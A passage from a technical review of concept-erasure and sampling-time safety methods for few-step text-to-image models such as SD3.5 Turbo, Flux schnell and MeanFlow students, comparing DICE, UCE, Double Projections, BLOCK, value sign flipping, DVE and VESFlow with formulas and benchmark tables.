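Ziv and Sharif tested DICE on the same 1,000 explicit prompts as the older methods. Each cell gives the value before and after erasure.

| Model | NudeNet | NudeNet@5 | SD-Checker | HPSv2, one step | HPSv2, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% → 3.2% | 58.7% → 12.3% | 66.5% → 43.1% | 0.2551 → 0.2425 | 0.2874 → 0.2830 |
| Flux schnell | 23.5% → 4.6% | 51.9% → 17.0% | 56.2% → 26.9% | 0.2886 → 0.2838 | 0.2909 → 0.2887 |
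| Flux SCFM | 32.8% → 5.3% | 63.9% → 18.9% | 70.7% → 42.2% | 0.2202 → 0.2194 | 0.2781 → 0.2774 |

DICE reduces the number of images that NudeNet flags for explicit nudity by 90% on Turbo, 81% on schnell and 84% on Flux SCFM. By this measure, the students are at least as safe as their teachers after ESD (3.2% against 8.2% for SD3.5, and 5.3% against 5.7% for Flux). But they are less safe by the stricter SD-Checker, which still flags 43.1% of Turbo's images and 42.2% of Flux SCFM's, compared with 38.9% and 32.5% for the teachers after ESD.

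Image quality drops most on Turbo with one step, where the HPSv2 score falls by 0.013, about three times as much as with four steps. A one-step image depends entirely on the prediction at $\sigma = 1$, where Turbo is most sensitive to changes, and no later steps can correct errors.

On Flux SCFM, the lightly distilled student, DICE is barely better than a well-tuned ESD. On the milder I2P prompts, NudeNet flags 1.8% of images after either method, and ESD is slightly ahead on all four safety measures. ESD also has the better FID (20.7 against 25.6). DICE's advantage is much clearer on the two adversarially distilled models.

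DICE also does better than the older methods at erasing violence. It reduces the share of images that the Q16 classifier flags from 56.4% to 22.2% on Turbo, from 59.7% to 31.7% on schnell and from 59.7% to 37.8% on Flux SCFM. EraseAnything, the best older method, reached 43.2%, 35.6% and 50.5% on the same three models. Erasing violence from Turbo lowered its four-step HPSv2 score by 0.013, much more than erasing nudity did.

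Ziv and Sharif didn't run DICE on SD3.5 Large or Flux dev. It might remove just as much from an ordinary model, which would make it a stronger erasure method in general rather than one specifically suited to fast models. They also didn't compare it with GEM, EraseFlow or FlowErase-RL, and the reviewers who accepted the paper asked for comparisons with more methods designed for flow matching.

### Replacing parts of DICE

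Ziv and Sharif tested the two design choices by replacing them one at a time. One version used on-policy latents instead of re-noised images. The other used the flow-matching target instead of the frozen student's prediction.

| Model | Version | NudeNet | SD-Checker | HPSv2, one step | HPSv2, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | on-policy latents | 2.7% | 23.4% | 0.2219 | 0.2652 |
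| SD3.5 Turbo | flow-matching target | 12.5% | 52.7% | 0.2317 | 0.2772 |
| Flux schnell | on-policy latents | 8.0% | 27.9% | 0.2811 | 0.2794 |
| Flux schnell | flow-matching target | 10.3% | 38.5% | 0.2831 | 0.2884 |
| Flux SCFM | on-policy latents | 1.3% | 17.4% | 0.2056 | 0.2650 |
| Flux SCFM | flow-matching target | 6.0% | 45.3% | 0.2185 | 0.2753 |

The flow-matching target made both erasure and image quality worse on every model, much worse on Turbo and schnell and slightly worse on Flux SCFM. This fits the explanation above, since SCFM's training stays closest to ordinary flow matching.

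With on-policy latents, SD-Checker's rate fell by about half or more on Turbo and Flux SCFM. But Ziv and Sharif describe the images as visibly degraded, so some of the apparent gain may come from detectors failing to recognise bodies. Re-noising mainly protects image quality. It doesn't explain why DICE erases more than ESD, because DICE with on-policy latents still leaves far less nudity than ESD on Turbo and schnell.

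The remaining possible reasons for the improvement over ESD are the attention term, the preservation term and the adapter's size. Ziv and Sharif didn't test DICE without the attention term. EraseAnything uses the same term and barely affected Turbo, so the attention term alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### What remains under adversarial prompts

Adversarial prompts still get past DICE fairly often.

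| Prompt set | SD3.5 Turbo | Flux schnell | Flux SCFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 12.3% | 31.9% | 22.4% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.5% | 45.5% | 50.0% |

These are the lowest rates of any method Ziv and Sharif tested, although the lead on Flux SCFM under UnlearnDiffAtk is only about two prompts (50.0% against 54.5% for ESD). They also report that ReFlux doesn't meaningfully raise the unsafe rate on few-step models, but they give no figures. They suggest that ReFlux optimises much the same objective as an erasure method in reverse, so the fragility that hinders erasure may hinder ReFlux too.

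### A loss on finished images

*Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, drops the step-by-step target. Its loss depends only on the images that the model finally produces. Let $p^*$ be the original model's distribution and $p_\theta$ the edited model's. The starting objective has one part for the concept $c$ and one for ordinary prompts $c'$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[\log p_\theta(c\mid x_0)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(x_0\mid c')\,\|\,p_\theta(x_0\mid c')\big)$$

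The first part makes the concept hard to recognise in images generated for it. The second keeps other images unchanged, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

Neither part is computable directly, so Zhang and colleagues derive a substitute in three steps. First, Bayes' rule gives $\log p_\theta(c\mid x_0) = \log p_\theta(x_0\mid c) - \log p_\theta(x_0) + \text{const}$. If the edit is small, the original model's null-prompt distribution can stand in for $p_\theta(x_0)$. The erasure part then becomes another divergence:

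$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p^*(x_0\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

Second, the divergence between two sets of images is never larger than the average divergence between images that start from the same noise $x_1$. Minimising that average therefore lowers an upper bound on the divergence between the sets.

Third, a flow-matching sampler turns each noise sample into exactly one image, $F_\theta(x_1,c)$. Zhang and colleagues treat this image as the centre of a narrow Gaussian with variance $s^2$. The divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. Dropping the constant gives the loss:

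$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|F_\theta(x_1,c) - F_{\theta^*}(x_1,\varnothing)\big\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|F_\theta(x_1,c') - F_{\theta^*}(x_1,c')\big\|_2^2$$

For example, the edited model learns to turn a noise sample and the prompt "a gun" into the image the original model generates from the same noise with no prompt. This is stricter than the starting objective, which any set of images without guns would satisfy.

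The loss doesn't extrapolate, so it has no $\eta$. A hidden guidance scale therefore can't multiply the target, which is always a picture that the student can produce. However, the loss as printed relies on the student's null-prompt output, which distillation may have degraded.

The experiments seem to have reduced this dependence. Zhang and colleagues describe their training data as pairs of images, one from a prompt containing the concept and one from a matching neutral prompt. If the neutral image replaces the null-prompt image in the loss, the method works much like the anchor methods. They also discard pairs whose backgrounds differ, to focus the loss on the concept. Nudity remained in 28% of images without this filter and 4% with it.

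### Backpropagation through every step

Changing a weight affects every sampling step, and each step affects the ones after it. Training on the finished image therefore requires computing the gradient back through all the steps. Ordinary backpropagation would store the network's activations for every step, which would take far too much memory for a model with schnell's 12 billion parameters.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only the latent between steps. During backpropagation, the code works from the last step to the first, rerunning each step from its stored latent, computing its gradient and then discarding its activations. Activation memory therefore stays about the same however many steps the sampler takes.

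The computing time still grows with the number of steps. A backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so each sampling step takes the equivalent of about four forward passes: one to generate, one to rebuild the activations and two for the gradient. A four-step run therefore takes roughly 16 and a 50-step run roughly 200. The method suits a few-step generator for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues chose schnell partly because they had limited computing resources.

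They also derive a version that compares the two models at every step. It resembles the ESD loss with $\eta = 0$. They argue that its estimates have higher variance because it sums more terms, and that it requires storing every latent, but they don't compare the two versions experimentally.

### Switching neurons off

Zhang and colleagues don't adjust the weights. They learn which neurons to switch off:

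$$\theta = M\odot\theta^*, \qquad M\in\{0,1\}$$

They reason that fine-tuning may leave a concept in the network and only change which prompts reach it, whereas removing the connections should be harder to bypass. A separate switch for every weight would take too many computing resources, so one switch covers a whole neuron. The switches take values between 0 and 1 during training, and the code rounds them to 0 or 1 afterwards. Training takes 400 updates on one H100, with $\beta = 0.01$ and only 20 prompts.

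Masking only the feed-forward layers left nudity in 58% of images, masking only the normalisation layers left it in 28%, and masking both left it in 4%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why masking both works so much better.

| Concepts erased from schnell | Before | After | FID after (40.4 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (gun, knife, drug) | 100% | 43% | 43.6 |
| Characters, e.g. Hulk and Batman | 100% | 10% | 44.4 |
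| Art styles, e.g. Picasso and Monet | 37% | 1% | 41.5 |
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 64% | 4% | 41.3 |

The result for characters is far better than ESD's 81%, and unlike Concept Ablation, the method did not ruin other images. Objects are harder to erase, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the objects' small size in the picture. The squared-distance loss may also contribute, since a knife covers little of the image and so adds little to the loss.

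The method also resists adversarial prompts fairly well, with 12% to 19% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still producing nudity. This looks better than DICE's 31.9% on the same model, but the two groups used different versions and thresholds of NudeNet, and ESD also scored better in Zhang and colleagues' tests. They didn't try the finished-image loss with ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the success comes from the loss rather than the mask.

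### Closed-form edits

UCE, SPEED and Double Projections compute the new weights directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reduces this family to one least-squares problem: find a matrix that treats the erased concept as the original matrix treated a replacement. UCE adds a term for the concepts to keep:

$$\min_W\ \sum_i\big\|W c_i - W_0 c_i^*\big\|_2^2 + \sum_j\big\|W c_j - W_0 c_j\big\|_2^2$$

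Here $W_0$ is an original weight matrix that processes text, $c_i$ is the embedding of a concept to erase, $c_i^*$ is the embedding of its replacement, and $c_j$ is the embedding of a concept to keep. The solution takes one matrix inversion:

$$W = W_0\Big(\sum_i c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top + \sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

In early Stable Diffusion models, UCE edits the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. In Flux and SD3.5, Ziv and Sharif edit only the first text layers. Deeper in the network, text tokens have already mixed with image tokens, so a concept no longer has one fixed vector to use in UCE's formula.

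These edits avoid the guidance problem because the formula contains no velocity, null-prompt prediction or noise level. If "church" becomes "factory" before the image network runs, any built-in guidance strengthens the factory. The calculation also doesn't depend on the number of sampling steps. This would explain why UCE keeps its modest effect on few-step students.

The edit depends on words, so it can miss prompts that lead to a nude picture without naming nudity. SPEED left the four-step HPSv2 scores of all three students almost unchanged, but it also removed very little nudity.

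### Double Projections

Least squares spreads its errors over all the concepts, including those it is supposed to keep. Suppose the matrix is a single row, $W_0 = (2,0)$, and the concept to erase is $(1,0)$. The original output for this concept is 2, and the replacement's output is 0. The concepts to keep are $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with outputs of 0 and 2. UCE produces $W = (0.67, 0.67)$. The erased concept now gives 0.67 instead of 0, and the two kept concepts give 0.67 and 1.33 instead of 0 and 2, so all three outputs are off by 0.67.

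In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group) require that the edit leave every listed concept exactly as it was. The developer lists some safe concepts, and the first projection chooses the replacement by finding the combination of their embeddings closest to the concept being erased. With only one safe concept, the method uses it directly, as UCE does.

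The second projection restricts the edit to directions that the kept concepts don't use. If the columns of $U$ span those directions, $x = U^\top c$ is the part of the erased concept that lies outside the kept ones, and the edit is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,x^\top U^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

In the example, if the developer protects only $(0,1)$, the edit gives $W = (0,0)$. This erases the concept fully and leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged, but the unprotected $(1,1)$ falls from 2 to 0. If the developer protects both, no usable direction remains and the method can't erase anything. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, so a usable direction usually remains. But if a concept lies close to the protected ones, $x$ is short and the edit becomes large, which makes it more likely to alter unprotected concepts.

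Zhang and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Flux, one at a time, and measured how often a classifier recognised the objects.

| Measure | UCE | Double Projections |
|---|---|---|
| Erased object still recognised (90.6% before) | 23.9% | 1.3% |
| Loss of accuracy on the other nine | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |

The 1.3% is the average of the ten printed results, although the paper reports it as 1.0%. The running text also mistakenly gives UCE's erasure figure, 23.9%, as its loss on other objects.

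Some of UCE's failures probably come from its code, which edits only the last word of a phrase. Replacing "ball" with "sphere" turns "golf ball" into "golf sphere", and the model still draws a golf ball. Golf balls remained recognisable in 76% of images, and gas pumps, where "gas pump" becomes "gas dispenser", in 73%. But "church" is a single word and churches still survived in 63%, so word choice alone doesn't explain the difference. With Double Projections, churches were recognisable in 12% of images when the replacement was "factory" and in 3% when it was a combination of "tower" and "factory".

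On Flux, Double Projections edits the text encoder's embedding layer, where the words in a prompt have not yet influenced one another. This makes preservation more exact, but someone with the model's files could probably undo the erasure by swapping in an unedited copy of the encoder. The results come only from prompts that name the object, which is the easiest case for an edit to the vocabulary. The paper doesn't specify which Flux model it used. The calculation should work the same way for schnell as for Flux dev, but this is only a prediction.

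### Editing the layer between text and image

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, edit the model just after the text encoder, where SD3.5 and Flux both have a narrow layer that carries the text into the image network. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a transcoder, a small network that reproduces the layer's output but breaks it into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any word. A developer can then find the features that respond to a concept and redirect them.

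The transcoder learns from the original layer's inputs and outputs, so its training never runs the image network. Like the closed-form edits, it therefore doesn't depend on guidance or step count. On Flux dev, BLOCK removed artists' styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the baselines. Kumar and colleagues also report that BLOCK keeps working as a developer removes more concepts, while repeated closed-form edits accumulate damage. They tested SD3.5 Large and Flux dev but no few-step model.

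They describe the edit as persistent even when users have the weights, because swapping the text encoder doesn't undo it and the model can't run without the layer. That holds if the original weights were never public, but a user of Flux dev or schnell could restore the original layer from an earlier download.

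## Changing the velocity while sampling

A developer can also erase a concept during sampling, without changing the weights. The sampling code alters each predicted velocity before using it to move the latent. This needs no training, and the developer can adjust its strength at any time. The oldest version is the negative prompt, which doesn't work on most fast models.

### Why negative prompts fail on fast models

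With the negative prompt $n$ in place of the null prompt, and $y$ as the user's prompt, the guidance formula becomes

$$v = v_\theta(z,n) + \omega\,\big(v_\theta(z,y) - v_\theta(z,n)\big)$$

This requires a second pass through the network at every step, which single-pass distilled models omit. The model card for *FIBO Lite*, a few-step generator distilled first for guidance and then with SCFM, lists skipping the negative-prompt pass as one reason the model is faster.

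Restoring the second pass doesn't help much. *VSF* gives an example from SD3.5 Turbo, with four steps and a guidance scale of 2.8, where the prompt described a Canadian winter landscape and the negative prompt was "lake". The lake stayed in the picture, and the trees came out badly oversaturated. As with ordinary guidance on these models, the two predictions diverge too far in one step for the extrapolation to work.

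Negative prompts are also weak, even in ordinary models, when the user asks for exactly what they forbid, because the bracket in the formula is then zero and the sampler follows the prediction for the forbidden concept. *Differential Vector Erasure* tested this on Flux dev with 12 kinds of object. Negative prompts lowered recognition of the forbidden object only from 88.3% to 82.9%, and they lowered recognition of the other objects to 71.7%. They did much better on I2P, where prompts are longer and often don't name nudity, cutting NudeNet's detections from 605 to 163.

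Other sampling-time methods make a small correction at each step and rely on the corrections adding up. In Choi and Yoon's one-dimensional toy model, the corrections carry most samples into the safe region over 20 steps, but with two steps many samples still end up outside it. Larger corrections can damage the image by pushing the latent outside what the model has learned to handle. Some methods also make corrections during only part of sampling. Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), which pushes the estimated clean image away from unsafe examples, normally acts only in the first fifth of the noise range, and Choi and Yoon found that this had almost no effect on a four-step model.

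Editing the prompt's embedding before sampling avoids the problem of too few steps. But the best-known methods of this kind, SAFREE and Semantic Surgery, rely on CLIP's text encoder, which places nudity-related prompts close together. Choi and Yoon found that T5, the main encoder in Flux, places the same prompts much farther apart, so there is no single direction to remove. On an eight-step version of Flux, SAFREE did not change the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks, which stayed at 64.6%.

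### Negative guidance inside the attention layers

Two methods restore negative prompts by working on attention features instead of velocities. Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG), from Chen and colleagues, computes each attention layer's output for the positive prompt, $Z^+$, and for the negative prompt, $Z^-$, and extrapolates:

$$\tilde Z = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+ - Z^-)$$

NAG then shrinks any feature that has grown too long relative to $Z^+$ and blends the result with $Z^+$. On four-step schnell, this improved FID from 25.5 to 24.5. But the negative prompt in that test was "Low resolution, blurry", so the result concerns image quality and provides little evidence about whether NAG can remove a concept.

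Value sign flipping, the method that *VSF* introduces, makes the correction depend on where the unwanted thing is appearing. In attention, each image token takes a weighted average of the *values* that the text tokens carry, and the weights depend on how well the image token's *query* matches each text token's *key*. The method adds the negative prompt's tokens to the list and reverses the sign of their values:

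$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(K^+\oplus K^-)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\big(V^+\oplus -\alpha V^-\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two lists of tokens. Suppose the negative prompt is "wheels" and $\alpha = 1$. An image patch where a wheel is forming might give 60% of its attention to the negative tokens, so its output is $0.4V^+ - 0.6V^-$. A patch of sky might give them 5%, so its output is $0.95V^+ - 0.05V^-$. The wheel therefore gets a strong correction, while the sky barely changes.

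In SD3.5 and Flux, text tokens also attend to one another, so reversed values would corrupt the text. The method therefore keeps two copies of the negative prompt. The ordinary copy passes from layer to layer as usual, and only the image tokens can attend to the reversed copy.

The evaluation in the method's paper used 200 pairs of prompts in which the negative prompt names an essential part of the object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. A multimodal language model judged the images.

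| Method | Unwanted part absent | Main request followed | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
| NAG, retuned for removal | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| Value sign flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| Value sign flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28-step model | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

Value sign flipping on a few-step model works better than ordinary negative prompts on a slow model, but its strong setting still leaves the unwanted part in 45% of images. The test prompts are deliberately hard, since few training images show a bicycle without wheels. A clothed person should be easier to draw, but the paper has no results for nudity or violence, so the method's value for safety is unknown.

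### Differential Vector Erasure

Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) works on the velocities themselves and doesn't need a null prompt. The developer chooses the concept to erase, $c$, and an anchor, $a$, such as "dressed" for nudity. At each step, the sampler computes the difference between the model's predictions for them:

$$\Delta = v_\theta(z,a) - v_\theta(z,c)$$

Adding a multiple of $\Delta$ to every velocity would push every image towards the anchor, including a picture of an apple. On Flux dev, this crude version left only 22 of the 605 detections on I2P, but it also raised FID from 21.3 to 41.5. DVE therefore first measures how far the velocity for the user's prompt points along $\Delta$:

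$$s = \frac{v_\theta(z,y)\cdot\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

A negative score means that the velocity points towards the concept. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, which is zero or negative, the sampler uses a corrected velocity:

$$v_{\text{corr}} = v_\theta(z,y) + \gamma\,(\tau - s)\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The paper defines velocities as pointing from noise to image, but reversing the sign of all of them leaves these formulas unchanged.

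Suppose the model predicts $(1,2)$ for the concept and $(1,0)$ for the anchor. Then $\Delta = (0,-2)$, which points straight down. With $\tau = -0.5$ and $\gamma = 3$, three prompts might give these results:

| User's prompt | Velocity | Score $s$ | Velocity after DVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| a naked woman | (2, 2) | −2 | (2, −2.5) |
| a dressed woman | (2, 0) | 0 | unchanged |
| an apple | (3, 0.2) | −0.2 | unchanged |

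A threshold of zero would have altered the apple to $(3,-0.4)$. The negative threshold protects it but also weakens the correction to the first prompt, which would end at $(2, 0.5)$ if $\gamma$ were 1. A larger $\gamma$ makes up for this.

The example works because the shared part of the concept and anchor predictions, $(1,0)$, is perpendicular to $\Delta$. If the predictions were $(1,3)$ and $(1,1)$, $\Delta$ would be the same, but the anchor prompt would score −1 and DVE would correct it unnecessarily. Real velocities are much longer than the differences between prompts, so even a small shared component along $\Delta$ could shift the scores. The threshold absorbs some of this shift. Measuring the user's velocity relative to the anchor's would address the problem more directly, but the paper doesn't try that.

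On Flux dev with 28 steps, $\gamma = 3$ and $\tau = -15$, DVE left 146 detections on I2P, compared with 199 for EraseAnything, and barely changed FID. On the longest of three versions of the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts, attacks succeeded 95.8% of the time against the original model, 67.4% against EraseAnything and 9.5% against DVE. DVE also cut recognition of erased objects from 88.3% to 3.3%, while other objects remained recognisable 86.3% of the time. The same settings reduced detections from 277 to 77 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so they don't seem to depend closely on the model.

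DVE makes three passes per step instead of one, which triples the time per image from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first eight of the 28 steps takes 8.56 seconds and leaves 212 detections. Computing $\Delta$ in advance instead, as an average over two sample prompts, adds almost no time but leaves 226 detections and raises FID to 25.3.

### Deriving a safe velocity

VESFlow, Choi and Yoon's method, uses a detector instead of an anchor. It aims for a safe velocity $\tilde v$, the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over the image-noise pairs that could have produced the latent and whose image is safe. The usual velocity averages over all the pairs that could have produced the latent.

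The relation between velocity and score holds for both averages. Subtracting one from the other cancels the terms in $z$:

$$\tilde v(z,y) - v(z,y) = -\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\Big[\nabla_z\log p(z\mid y,\text{safe}) - \nabla_z\log p(z\mid y)\Big]$$

Bayes' rule gives

$$p(z\mid y,\text{safe}) = \frac{p(\text{safe}\mid z,y)\;p(z\mid y)}{p(\text{safe}\mid y)}$$

The denominator doesn't depend on $z$, so its gradient is zero, and the bracket reduces to a single term:

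$$\tilde v(z,y) - v(z,y) = -\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\,\nabla_z\log p(\text{safe}\mid z,y)$$

The sampler follows the velocity backwards, so this change moves the latent towards images that are more likely to be safe.

A detector supplies the missing probability. Let $g(x)$ be its estimate of the probability that image $x$ is unsafe. VESFlow applies it to the estimated clean image, $\hat x_0 = z - \sigma v$, and uses $1 - g(\hat x_0)$ as the probability of a safe result. The edit becomes

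$$\Delta v = \frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)}$$

The sampler adds $\lambda\,\Delta v$ to the velocity, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The denominator multiplies the gradient by 10 when the detector gives a 90% probability that the image is unsafe, but by only 1.1 when that probability is 10%. When the detector gives a high probability that the image is safe, its gradient is close to zero and the velocity hardly changes.

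This formula relies on two approximations. In one, the detector scores the average of the possible images, whereas the exact formula would score each image and average the scores. At high noise, an ordinary model's average is blurry, and a detector may find no nudity in it even if half the possible images show some. The approximation may therefore suit few-step students better, because their first estimate is already sharp.

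The formula also takes the detector's gradient with respect to $\hat x_0$, not $z$. This avoids a compute-intensive backward pass through the generator, but it leaves out how $\hat x_0$ changes with $z$.

### Capping the first correction

The factor $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$ is infinite at $\sigma = 1$, where every run starts. VESFlow replaces it with

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\min(\sigma_{\max},\sigma)+\varepsilon}$$

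With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 0.95$, the factor at four equally spaced steps is 16.7, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3, in order. Raising $\sigma_{\max}$ to 0.99 triples the first value to 50 and leaves the others unchanged. Most of the correction therefore happens in the first step, unless the detector's gradient is much smaller there.

The infinity probably comes from omitting the derivative. In an exactly trained flow-matching model, the sensitivity of $\hat x_0$ to $z$ shrinks in proportion to $1-\sigma$ as the latent approaches pure noise, which would cancel the growth of the factor. Choi and Yoon don't discuss this, but they leave a more principled treatment of the first step to future work.

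A MeanFlow model predicts the average velocity over a step, so the exact edit would be the average of $\Delta v$ over that step. VESFlow instead uses the value of $\Delta v$ at the start of the step, assuming that $\Delta v$ changes slowly. But with the 0.95 cap and four equal steps, the factor changes enough that its starting value is 1.6 to 2.2 times its average over the step. This excess is similar at every step, so a smaller $\lambda$ can largely compensate for it.

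### Results on an eight-step and a four-step model

Choi and Yoon tested VESFlow on FLUX.1-lite with eight steps and on its MeanFlow student with four. The student comes from *Few-Step Distillation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Pu, Han and colleagues, 2025), which adapted several distillation methods to FLUX.1-lite and compared them.

FLUX.1-lite isn't a few-step generator, although Choi and Yoon describe both models that way. Its distillation reduced Flux dev to 8 billion parameters but didn't reduce the number of sampling steps. The model card, Freepik's *Flux.1 Lite* (2024), describes distillation for 20 to 32 steps and recommends staying in that range. The eight-step results therefore come from an ordinary multi-step model run with too few steps, and only the MeanFlow results show how the methods work on a step-distilled student.

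Besides DVE and SGF, the comparison includes Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), which adjusts the prompt's embedding during sampling to improve a detector's safety score. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that still produced an unsafe image.

| Model and method | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-lite, 8 steps | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% | 62.3 |
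| with STG | 65.8% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 62.3 |
| with SGF | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% | 62.2 |
| with DVE | 29.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 61.2 |
| with VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 62.1 |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% | 60.0 |
| with STG | 67.1% | 40.3% | 76.0% | 60.1 |
| with SGF | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% | 60.5 |
| with DVE | 57.0% | 33.1% | 68.8% | 64.3 |
| with VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% | 60.0 |

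On the four-step student, VESFlow is the only sampling-time method with a large effect on nudity. It cuts successful Ring-A-Bell prompts from 56 to 12 out of 79. Its effect on violence is smaller, and transferred ESD and EraseAnything edits do slightly better there (48.4% and 46.0%). Choi and Yoon had no ready-made violence detector, so they trained a small one on I2P. They also kept the strength they had chosen for nudity. A better detector or tuning the strength separately for violence might improve the result.

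An edit that follows a detector's gradient might produce unsafe images that the detector classifies as safe. The evaluation avoids this problem for nudity by guiding VESFlow with a CLIP-based detector and scoring the images with NudeNet. Choi and Yoon also tried NudeNet as the guide and had two multimodal language models, LLaVA and GPT-4o, judge the images. The choice of guide made little difference.

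SGF's poor results come partly from its original code, which adds fresh noise after each correction. Only a long run can absorb this noise. When Choi and Yoon removed it, the Ring-A-Bell nudity rate on FLUX.1-lite fell from 72.2% to 60.8%, still close to the 64.6% with no method applied. They tuned the strength of all the baselines and, for SGF and STG, also tried applying the correction throughout the run. But they chose settings that preserved image quality, so some of these methods could probably remove more if lower image quality were acceptable.

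### Where DVE does better

DVE beats VESFlow on violence in FLUX.1-lite (17.6% against 42.8%), but Choi and Yoon argue that it does so by discarding the user's request. For a prompt about a bigot holding a gun on the subway, DVE at the reported strength ($\gamma = 1.5$) produced an unrelated outdoor scene. At $\gamma = 1$ it kept more of the requested scene and turned the gun into something like a branch. This is only one example, and they don't measure how often it happens with violent prompts.

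In the nudity tests with $\gamma = 1.5$, DVE's images had an HPSv2 score of 0.220 for the original prompts, almost the same as unrelated pictures (0.218). VESFlow scored 0.259 and the unedited model 0.261. With $\gamma = 1$, DVE matched the unedited model's score, but 41.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26.6% for VESFlow, so VESFlow removed more nudity at similar quality.

DVE also loses most of its effect on the student. On Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts, it removed 55% of the unsafe images from FLUX.1-lite but only 20% from the MeanFlow model. This is probably because DVE, like ESD, subtracts one prompt's prediction from another's, and in a few-step student that difference can contain much more than the concept. VESFlow avoids this problem by using a single prediction.

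DVE's main advantage is that it needs only two phrases. It can erase a French horn or a painter's style without a classifier for either, and a language model can choose the anchors. The objects DVE was meant to erase were still recognisable in 6.7% of images when GPT-5.3 chose the anchors and in 3.3% when people did.

### How much depends on the first step

Skipping the first correction avoids the infinite factor but makes VESFlow much weaker. The table shows the success rate of Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts.

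| Treatment of the first step | FLUX.1-lite, 8 steps | MeanFlow, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 58.2% | 26.6% |
| Cap at $\sigma_{\max} = 0.95$ | 36.7% | 15.2% |
| Cap at $\sigma_{\max} = 0.99$ | 26.6% | 6.3% |

Choi and Yoon say this supports earlier findings that safety guidance matters most early in sampling. The result also fits the evidence that fast models fix an image's layout in the first step. But the first correction is much larger than the others by design, so skipping it removes most of the total correction. A fairer test would move the same amount of correction to a later step. Even without the first correction, VESFlow cut the student's rate from 70.9% to 26.6%, so corrections at later steps can evidently still remove much of the nudity.

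The main results use the 0.99 cap for FLUX.1-lite and the 0.95 cap for the student, although 0.99 removes more nudity from both. The higher cap can damage ordinary images. In a test on the student with NudeNet as the guide, applying the edit to every prompt at the highest strength raised FID from 60.0 to 75.8 with the 0.99 cap and to 65.3 with the 0.95 cap.

### The prompt filter and the running time

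This damage mostly doesn't affect ordinary prompts because VESFlow doesn't edit the velocity for them. Before sampling, a filter compares the prompt's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed list of unsafe words. VESFlow edits the velocity only if the highest similarity exceeds 0.3.

| Method | Seconds per image, FLUX.1-lite at 8 steps |
|---|---|
| No method | 0.95 |
| SGF | 0.96 |
| STG | 3.15 |
| DVE | 2.92 |
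| VESFlow without the filter | 2.16 |
| VESFlow with the filter | 0.96 |

The last figure applies only when the filter lets a prompt through unedited. The times varied by about a thousandth of a second over 20 prompts, which suggests that none of the prompts triggered an edit. An unsafe prompt still takes about 2.2 seconds.

The filter also explains why FID barely changes in the main comparison, because it leaves the images for most harmless prompts identical to the original model's. Without the filter, VESFlow at its usual strength raised FLUX.1-lite's FID only from 62.3 to 63.6, so the edit itself is fairly gentle at that setting. Tripling the strength raised FID to 67.5.

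A filter on words creates a new weak point. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the success rate of attacks on FLUX.1-lite from 26.6% to 54.4%, because more of the adversarial prompts passed unedited. An attacker who knows about the filter could look for prompts that score below 0.3 and still produce nudity, and VESFlow would not stop them. Choi and Yoon don't test such an attack. A cautious developer could turn the filter off and accept the extra second per image.

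### Dependence on the detector and the sampling code

VESFlow needs a separate detector for every concept, and running several takes more time. Few of the concepts people want to erase have good detectors, and a new one has to give useful gradients on half-finished images as well as classify finished ones correctly. Choi and Yoon tested only nudity and violence, both on the Flux family, and they don't claim that the method works for self-harm, hate symbols or copyrighted characters.

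A company that already has a good detector could instead run it on the finished image and refuse to show anything it flags. VESFlow has a practical advantage over that filter because the user still gets a picture, usually a harmless version of the request. A company could also use both, preferably with different detectors, so that one might flag an image the other misses.

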